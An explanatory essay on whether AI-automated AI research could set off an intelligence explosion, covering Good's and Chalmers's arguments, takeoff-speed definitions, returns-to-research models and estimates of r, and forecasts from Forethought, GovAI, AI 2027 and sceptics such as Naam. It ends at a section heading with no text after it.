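# Intelligence explosion and machine-written research: how fast could AI outrun human understanding?

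## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress at the earlier pace happen in months or less. People have debated the possibility since the late 1950s, but for most of that time no machine could do any of the work of improving AI. Now AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare training material for the next models. It is unclear whether that help will compound, and whether people will be able to follow what the machines produce. The answer to the second question may not depend on the answer to the first.

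One small case involves both AI helping to improve AI and output that people struggle to keep up with. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of a leading AI company, speaking at a workshop in July 2025, described using in-house AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. A training environment is a simulated task, with some way of scoring the result, on which a model practises. If reading one carefully takes half an hour, reading them all would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and by then the company has probably started on another model. The environments may make the next model better at producing environments, and so on. Even if that loop fizzles out, the employee has a thousand environments that he can use, and perhaps test by sampling, but barely understands.

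### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, gave the idea its name. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could go to work designing an even better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. The passage that everyone quotes comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Laid out in steps, with one that Good left implicit, it runs:

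1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine itself. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for that machine and for each one after it, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

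The fourth step is the implicit one, which the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out in *The Singularity* (2010). He also rebuilt the argument as a formal induction and identified the assumption he thought most crucial, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if, for example, a 10 percent gain in one generation yielded only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Every machine in that series would be better than its maker, as Good said, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

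The argument also depends less on "intelligence" than it seems to. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, and he offers programming as a candidate. Other abilities then increase only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. He found such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

The five steps include nothing about time. They would all hold even if each machine took forty years to design its successor. Chalmers noticed this and added the premise that machines of greater than human intelligence run on hardware much faster than brains. With that premise he concluded that superintelligence comes "soon after" the first such machine, though by "soon" he still meant within decades.

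Chalmers describes a separate argument about time, which he calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but it leaves room for a great deal of acceleration before the limit. He treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent, since machines could become more intelligent at a steady pace, or run faster without becoming more intelligent. The claim about speed therefore rests on a premise that Good never stated, that each round of improvement takes much less time than the one before.

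The definition of an intelligence explosion now includes its speed. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes years of progress compressed into months or less. By that standard, Chalmers's conclusion could come true over some decades without an intelligence explosion.

Recursive self-improvement is the process, at whatever speed, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. The term covers very different arrangements. In one, a company's staff choose the research direction and a model writes much of the code, as at Anthropic, which credits its model Claude with 80 percent of its merged code. In another, no person takes part at any stage. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) fairly questions what the "self" is, since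 something has to supply the signal by which a system judges its own changes, and at present people supply a good part of it. Anyone who claims that recursive self-improvement has begun, or that it is impossible, should say how much of the work people still do.

### Slow is different from late

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Writers define slow and fast takeoffs in incompatible ways, and AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and prospects of AI, collects two of the definitions. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year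 interval in which it doubles.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, while one that grows 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. A five-year takeoff could count as moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's, so it is not very informative to say that someone "expects a slow takeoff" without saying whose definition is meant.

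Takeoff speed describes how long a takeoff lasts, not when it starts, though people also hear "slow" as "a long way off". A slow takeoff that began in 2028 and lasted five years would finish in 2033, well before a fast one that began in 2050 and lasted a week. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* adds that people usually mean "smooth" when they say "slow", and that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner. This is because progress starts to speed up earlier if weak systems already help with research.

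A smooth takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down safely. Without any sudden jump, Davidson's model had AI going from 20 percent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

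### What AI research consists of

An ordinary AI research project might begin with a researcher's idea that a model might learn arithmetic better if it saw the easy problems first. An engineer writes code to sort the training problems by difficulty. The team then runs an experiment, training several small models on the sorted data and several on unsorted data, and compares the results. If sorting helps, someone must judge whether it would also help a model a thousand times larger. If they decide it would, the change goes into the next big training run, which may occupy a large stock of chips for months.

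Toner and colleagues divide this work by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments for crashes, fix bugs, improve efficiency, and build datasets and simulated environments. At the time of the workshop, AI was adding most of its value in engineering. The companies also have other work to do, from raising money to renting hardware.

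The idea, the code and the training method are software, which a company can copy at almost no cost. Experiments and training runs need both software instructions and time on physical chips. Making chips and building data centres is physical work. The boundary matters because some forecasters predict a software-only explosion, driven by better algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed, and others have in mind a broader process that includes better hardware. Toner and colleagues count chip design and manufacture as AI research where they serve to improve AI, so "automating AI research" in their sense includes more than a software-only explosion would need.

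### Four rates

The question "How fast is research going?" has at least four answers, because producing results, checking them, understanding them and using them each happen at their own rate.

A language model can write two hundred bread recipes in a few minutes. Testing one takes an afternoon of baking, so a keen household might test two a week and need about two years to test them all. Understanding why a recipe works takes more than testing it. A baker who knows why a long, cold rise improves the flavour can adjust for a warm kitchen or a different flour, which someone who has only followed a successful recipe cannot do. The household eats perhaps four loaves a week however many good recipes it has, and a model that wrote recipes ten times as fast would not change what it eats.

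In AI research the gaps between the rates are different, because some work can be checked with almost no effort. A computer can test a program or check a sum, for example. Salvaggio describes how companies train models on problems whose answers a computer can mark, favouring the kind of text that led to right answers. He credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics, but doubts that the improvement carries over to work that a computer can't mark. Where checking is easy, then, AI can produce far more than any person could read, and the work can still be mostly correct.

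Mathematics has the strictest automatic check. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, which is precise enough that a computer doesn't have to guess at anything. The author, human or machine, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof. The program then tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms and what the author has already established, and it rejects the proof if any step does not. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author defines an even number as twice some whole number, takes two of them, 2*m* and 2*n*, and shows that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is also twice a whole number. The proof assistant confirms each of these steps, including the algebra that a human reader would accept without checking.

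A proof checker cannot confirm that the author defined the right thing. If someone mistakenly defined an even number as "four times some whole number", the checker could still accept their proof, but it would be a correct proof of a different theorem. So a person still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement, though perhaps not the proof itself, which could be a million lines long.

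Verification means establishing that a result is correct. A proof assistant can do this alone once the result is stated correctly, but its acceptance of a proof comes without an explanation. Understanding here means a person's ability to explain why the result holds, see what it depends on and use it elsewhere. Faster verification doesn't speed up understanding, except by sparing people the time they would spend trying to understand something false.

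Use has its own delays. In many fields, even the best experts cannot reach an answer by thinking alone, and must run one experiment and use the result to design the next. Toner and colleagues give this as one reason why AI could transform research inside AI companies well before it changed much outside them. Participants at their workshop disagreed about how long such a lag would last, and some saw little reason to expect one. Institutions can also delay use, for example when a technology works but a parliament has not settled what to allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and they worry that people would face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession during that time.

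### Solving a problem and finding one

All four rates apply only after somebody has chosen what to work on. An engineer who must cut the memory a training run uses has a set problem, because the target exists beforehand and everyone will know when the run meets it. A researcher who notices that a model's scores improve for a reason nobody had thought to test has found a problem. No target existed until then, and it may be unclear for a while whether there is anything real to study.

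Much real research falls in between. Salvaggio discusses a trial in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design the studies, carry them out and interpret the results. The papers' human authors then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing which hypotheses to consider and at recognising that an approach had failed. So even when the research question is set, answering it can involve many smaller problems that nobody has specified.

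### Explosion and being left behind

Good described the intelligence explosion and human intelligence being left behind in the same sentence, so it is easy to read them as one event. Participants at the 2025 workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds, and Toner and colleagues sketch four of these. In one, which is Good's picture, AI takes over more and more of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and human involvement and understanding fall towards zero. In another, AI automates coding and experiments but cannot originate research programmes or run data centres, so those tasks limit the pace and people stay closely involved.

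In the remaining two scenarios, rapid progress and a loss of human understanding need not occur together. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people remain central to the work. In the fizzle, AI automates more and more of the research, but the returns are too small to compound, and capabilities level off early. Even without an explosion, people could still lose their grasp of research that machines mostly carry out. Toner and colleagues remark that researchers already find it hard to fully understand what today's AI systems produce. A plateau in capabilities would not by itself make that output easier to understand.

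## The case that AI research will speed itself up explosively

Chalmers's argument depends on how large each improvement in AI is compared with the one before, but it doesn't include a figure for this ratio. The people who take an intelligence explosion most seriously have tried to find a way to measure the ratio.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described AI self-improvement in economic terms. An AI system uses part of its thinking to make AI better, and the better AI then does more or better thinking, part of which goes into the next round. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on the return on the reinvested thinking. A savings account that pays a steady 5 percent grows exponentially, but an explosion requires the interest rate to rise as the balance grows.

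Yudkowsky argued that AI would speed up its own improvement explosively, drawing on evidence from chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. He forecast an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", as quoted in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Later work in the same spirit uses narrower evidence, mostly from recent machine learning, and reaches more moderate conclusions.

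### A race between two forces

*Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development, involving software, chip technology and chip production. Most of the argument is about software, because a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as the model exists, whereas better chips must first be manufactured.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the standard version of the software argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from when AI can do everything a remote research employee at a leading AI company does, and assume the stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

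The immediate effect is a much larger workforce. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips behind a leading model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the figure to reach many millions within a few years. They caution that the earliest systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the computation needed would fall as software improved. They roughly guessed that the efficiency of AI software, which they thought was doubling about every six months, would then double every month or two.

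That would be a one-off jump in speed. Whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, which Eth and Davidson illustrate with a toy model. Suppose one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to make AI run twice as efficiently. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, the four systems then running take four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce doubles each time, because the number of papers needed triples.

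If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two systems write their three papers in a month and a half, the next doubling takes a little over a month, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. The break-even point, at which doublings neither speed up nor slow down, is when each one needs exactly twice as much work as the one before it.

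The general model replaces papers with two quantities: S, the level of AI software, and L, the amount of research labour. The growth rate of S is proportional to

L^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Most people assume a lower value, because researchers working at the same time duplicate effort and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

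Economists devised this kind of formula for ordinary economies, in which L is the number of human researchers. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that with a fixed number of people, technology in such a model cannot sustain even steady exponential growth. AI changes this because the software itself can do the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. Replacing L with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ − β).

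Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and more slowly if λ is smaller. The returns to research, r = λ/β, express this condition in one number, with the threshold at 1. r is also the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles.

### A worked example, and why it has to break

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7 percent less time. If the first doubling takes three months, the first ten take 22 months and improve software about a thousandfold. Each later set of ten takes half as long as the set before it. All the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first, so the software in the model becomes infinitely good a little under four years after the start.

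With the two values swapped, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. The first ten doublings take three and a half years and the next ten take seven. Software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. The two scenarios differ by 0.1 in each of two exponents, and no one can measure either exponent that precisely.

The model can be useful even if software can't become infinitely good, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it can. A fixed stock of chips presumably limits what any program can do. Growth is also limited by the time each improvement takes. After a hundred doublings in the example above, the next one would have to happen in about two hours. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and he shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks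 rapidly towards zero. For example, if designing, testing and deploying an improvement always takes at least a week, growth must eventually depart from the model, no matter how large each improvement is.

Ord also found a narrow class of curves that the standard model leaves out. For example, if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of S, software grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. So evidence that progress is speeding up would not be enough to show that software is on course to reach infinity by some finite date.

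These objections concern the end of the curve. The accelerating model could still describe AI progress well for a while, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run short of food. Ord adds that a model of this kind might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capabilities, because so much of the improvement happens in that time. He also thinks the model may understate the possibilities, because taken literally it has AI becoming cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but never more intelligent. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

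(Readers who go on to Ord's paper should know that his r is 1 + λ − β, so the 1.2 in the example is 1.1 in his notation. The threshold is 1 either way.)

Progress after automation could be fast even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year. They think that is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement from software, better chips and higher spending combined, and it would come when AI could already do all the work of an AI company's researchers. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63 percent as long as the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

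### Estimating r

r means the same thing whether people or machines do the research, so researchers can estimate it from past research. If research effort in a field doubles every twelve months and its software doubles in efficiency every nine months, r is roughly 12 divided by 9, or 1.3.

The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, found that training efficiency had doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch estimated research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. A more careful version of the division above gave a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems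 need to learn from, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Companies also improve models after the main training run, for instance by giving them tools or teaching them to reason at length, and this might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, might double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the historical figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. If AI could fully automate AI research, hardware stayed constant and people did nothing to prevent a software-only explosion, Eth and Davidson put the probability of one between 30 and 60 percent. They gave this estimate in a footnote because they didn't want readers to anchor on it.

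There are two reasons to distrust even the 1.4. A count of authors is a crude measure of research effort, since the average author may have become better or worse over the decade. Epoch also measured how efficiently people could *train* an image recogniser, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently a company can *run* its models. Eth and Davidson cite one comparison of the two, in which OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. Whether the two would also improve at similar rates for automated researchers is a guess.

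Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for an explosion, so they don't establish whether r is above or below it. The strongest claim they support is that an explosion is about as likely as not once AI can do all of the research.

### How big and how fast

An explosion in this sense could still be small. If r started at 1.05 and soon dropped below 1, progress would accelerate a little and then slow down. Davidson and his colleague Houlden used Forethought's simulations to estimate how much progress might happen before the explosion ended.

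They define full automation more precisely than Eth and Davidson did. In their definition, 30 AI systems of equal ability replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Three parameters determine most of the results.

One factor is how much software progress would speed up immediately. Multiplying the research labour by 900 would speed up progress by far less than 900 times, because researchers get in one another's way and the computing power for experiments stays the same. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers gave estimates ranging from 2 to 20 times for how much such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress. That corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. Other methods gave 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which they consider conservative.

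Another is r, for which they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They reach the median by a chain of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
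| Researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Software uses up some of its room for improvement before full automation | 1.2 |

Each step in the calculation is sensible, but the result is sensitive to small changes in any of them. For example, one step doubles the estimate from 1.4 to 2.8. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this multiplier should be 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2. If they had used the experiments alone and changed nothing else, the final figure would have been almost exactly 1.

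The remaining parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28 arithmetical operations, whereas a person seems to need brain activity equivalent to about 10^24 to learn what an adult knows. That suggests room for a ten-thousandfold gain just to match human learning, give or take a factor of a hundred. Human learning is itself probably far from the best possible, since people die before they can study for a thousand years, spend little of their lives on any one subject, and have brains that evolution designed by trial and error. In total, Davidson and Houlden allow for between 6 and 16 further tenfold improvements, each worth about a year of AI progress at recent rates. They say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

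The simulations draw values from these ranges at random, together with a value for how much parallel researchers get in one another's way, and play out the consequences many times. As software nears its ceiling, r falls steadily to zero, so no run goes on forever. The results are the following probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
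| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall progress, about half of which has recently come from more computing power. In the simulation, better software has to produce all of the progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress. Three years separated GPT-2, whose writing was mostly incoherent, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that from o3, which could reason through hard problems in mathematics and programming. Davidson and Houlden think that fitting thirty years of progress into one would take a major change in how AI works, or far greater efficiency gains than they expect.

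Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and ask readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers. Some results mostly restate the assumptions. For instance, the 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump follows from the chosen range for r, 0.4 to 3.6. The model also assumes that labour can substitute for computing power to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of 1), the assumption critics dispute most. The systems that come just before full automation may also have already found the easiest improvements. When Davidson and Houlden simulated gradual automation to allow for this, the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to about 32 percent, but they attributed the increase to the more aggressive parameter values in that version.

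The scenario also excludes all human bottlenecks, including pauses for people to understand what the AI has done. The simulations therefore can't show that an explosion would leave human understanding behind, because that is part of the set-up. They do suggest how much speed a company would give up if it insisted on understanding each step.

### The equivalent of millions of researchers

The September 2026 GovAI paper brought this argument to a much wider audience. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is better seen as endorsing and extending their argument than as independently confirming it.

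The argument starts from the fact that a company can copy an AI worker, whereas a human researcher takes decades to train. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers, but it could run far more if AI matched them. GovAI estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

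The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which Eth and Davidson had reason to doubt, at least for the earliest ones. It also measures labour rather than progress. GovAI argues that the extra labour would matter a lot, because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who thought a tenth as fast.

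Better software would let an automated research workforce grow without any new chips. The price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and much of the fall is due to better software. Even at the current pace of improvement, a fully automated workforce could grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

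GovAI takes its estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after eight or nine doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, reaching that tenfold speedup takes about 17 months. AI would then advance as far in five weeks as it now does in a year.

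This calculation deserves some suspicion. In the same model, software becomes infinitely good about two months after the tenfold speed-up, so the result comes from a part of the curve where nobody expects the model to hold for much longer. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the work done per month, when the usual worry is that they would get in one another's way. With the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden used, and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of a year and a half. That would still be very fast, but it shows that r determines only whether progress accelerates. Predicting how quickly requires knowing the two exponents separately.

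GovAI acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The 90 percent ranges for the three estimates of r are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies wholly above 1. Past improvements in software came while computing power was growing quickly, and some of them, such as the transformer design behind current language models, help much more at large scale than at small. Historical estimates may therefore count as software progress some gains that needed more chips, which would make r too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, which would make r too low. Nobody has settled how to measure software progress, since it is hard to put a model that is cheaper to run and one that can do something new on the same scale. Economists have also tested these formulas only on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would involve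 growth many times faster.

Factors other than diminishing returns could also slow or prevent an explosion. The paper finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent one. Training data may be another constraint, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Companies can also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research has many of those, but a field like biology depends on slow and expensive feedback from the physical world. Some research tasks may resist automation, though there are no data on which ones. A theoretical paper by Davidson and others finds that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome this, if it covers hardware as well as software. Long training runs may also slow progress, since those at leading companies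 can take three months or more. A company could keep improving an existing model between runs, but it is unclear by how much.

The paper's conclusions are fairly modest. A software-only explosion could happen by a coherent route that fits the existing evidence. AI does not yet raise researchers' productivity enough to set one off, but the newest systems are probably getting close. The paper's call for urgent preparation rests at least as much on the size of the stakes as on the probability of an explosion.

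### Putting dates on it

The models described so far have no start date. They begin when AI can do all of the research, whether that is in 2028 or 2058. The length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has recently doubled about every three months. If that continues, GovAI tentatively estimates that AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Completing such projects is still some way short of running a whole research programme, so it would not by itself meet the models' starting condition.

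The best-known attempt to forecast both the start and the speed of an intelligence explosion comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, includes a milestone called the "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human programmers but lags behind in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. A later milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researchers in everything and is far faster and more numerous.

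The forecasters relied less on r than Forethought did. According to Forethought, they mainly estimated how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without help from AI, then allowed for how much AI would speed them up. They put the speed-up at 5 times for the superhuman coder and 417 times for the superhuman researcher. Work that would have taken people a year would take about ten weeks at the first milestone and less than a day at the second.

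Those figures already allow for scarce computing power. AI researchers told the forecasters that their own work would be only about 40 percent slower with a tenth of their present computing power. The forecasters also considered how a huge supply of labour might use the chips better, by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and wasting fewer.

Each stage of the forecast is conditional. The figure of 5 applies only once a superhuman coder exists, and the figure of 417 only once AI has also acquired research taste, which is a different skill from programming and may not improve at the same rate. How long people would need on their own is a judgement, since nobody has ever developed a superhuman AI researcher. Forethought's model puts the probability of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027* at roughly 20 percent.

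## The case that progress will be fast but not explosive

Most people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming accept that AI already helps to build AI, and some of them expect faster progress in the next few years than ever before. They disagree with Forethought and GovAI about how much of each improvement in AI carries over into the next. Their strongest argument is that some of the gain is lost at every stage of AI research. A model with better scores isn't necessarily a better researcher, and a thousand extra agents may spend much of their time duplicating one another's work. On this view, the remaining gain speeds up research, perhaps by a lot, but not by enough to sustain the acceleration without outside help.

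Progress can be fast without being explosive because AI companies add chips, data and staff every year, and AI that helps improve itself can amplify the effect of those additions even when the feedback is too weak to cause an explosion on its own. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improving AI should either stall or explode, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. That is roughly true if nothing changes except the software.

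### How strong the loop would have to be

In a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, it works with increasing autonomy but still faces diminishing returns. In Type 5, the returns accelerate and AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. He sees real progress on the first two types, no clear evidence yet of Type 3, and certainly none of Type 4. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough, because new ideas get harder to find even when AI does all the research.

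Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the evidence Naam relies on. OpenAI's records show AI completing only short stretches of research on its own. Each increase in capability should speed up research less than the last, while further progress takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, reach a similar view. They find that progress has sped up but that each unit of it has required more resources, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

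To turn evidence like this into a multiple, one needs a definition of the loop's strength and a threshold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, supply both. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a model needs less computing power to train to a given level. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways:

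1. Directly, by changing how hard the next improvement is to find.
2. Through AI, because better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find improvements faster.

Each effect is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. The second effect has two links, so its strength is the product of two elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself if

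direct effect + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → new improvements) > 1

The threshold is 1 because, when algorithms are 1 percent better, each month's improvement must also be 1 percent bigger just to keep the same percentage rate of growth. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5. The route through AI must then supply more than 0.5. If it supplies 0.3, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down once outside inputs stop growing. (With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, this reduces to the condition that r exceeds 1.)

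Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough calibration using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for AI capability. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they see ample evidence that it has risen lately.

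By a rule of thumb from Epoch, which Naam quotes, five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Over five points, 15 percent a point compounds to almost exactly a doubling. So for acceleration to sustain itself, AI that can do tasks twice as long must make research about twice as productive. At 9 percent a point, it makes research only about 54 percent more productive.

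On these figures the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger to produce an explosion, compared with 5 to 10 times on the other estimate, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, with outside inputs growing steadily, a loop at 60 percent of the required strength eventually makes algorithmic progress two and a half times as fast as it would be with no loop. A loop at 10 to 20 percent of the required strength makes it only 11 to 25 percent faster. Neither produces an explosion, but people at an AI company would certainly notice the first speedup and might miss the second.

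How strong the feedback loop looks also depends on what is plotted on each axis. If the capabilities index rises by the same number of points every year, its percentage growth is falling, so progress is slower than exponential by the usual definition. By Epoch's rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals over the same period, which is exponential growth. The same history therefore looks like a fading loop when measured by the index and a loop exactly at the threshold when measured by the time horizon. A statement that the loop must be "5–10 times stronger" means little unless the axes are specified, and the chosen axes may be the wrong ones.

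Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by applying the threshold to algorithms and using capability only as an intermediate step. Rescaling capability raises one elasticity and lowers the other, so their product stays the same. But both elasticities must refer to the same kind of capability. If better algorithms raise benchmark scores, but finding new algorithms depends on something the benchmarks miss, the product doesn't measure a real feedback loop, however precise it is.

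Naam expects progress to be very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he argues that it won't run away, and he doubts that the acceleration had shown up by September. The best reply is that the loop's strength is changing. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a research note from METR, which tests AI systems, two of Cunningham's group review the proposed bottlenecks, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

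### What leaks out of the loop

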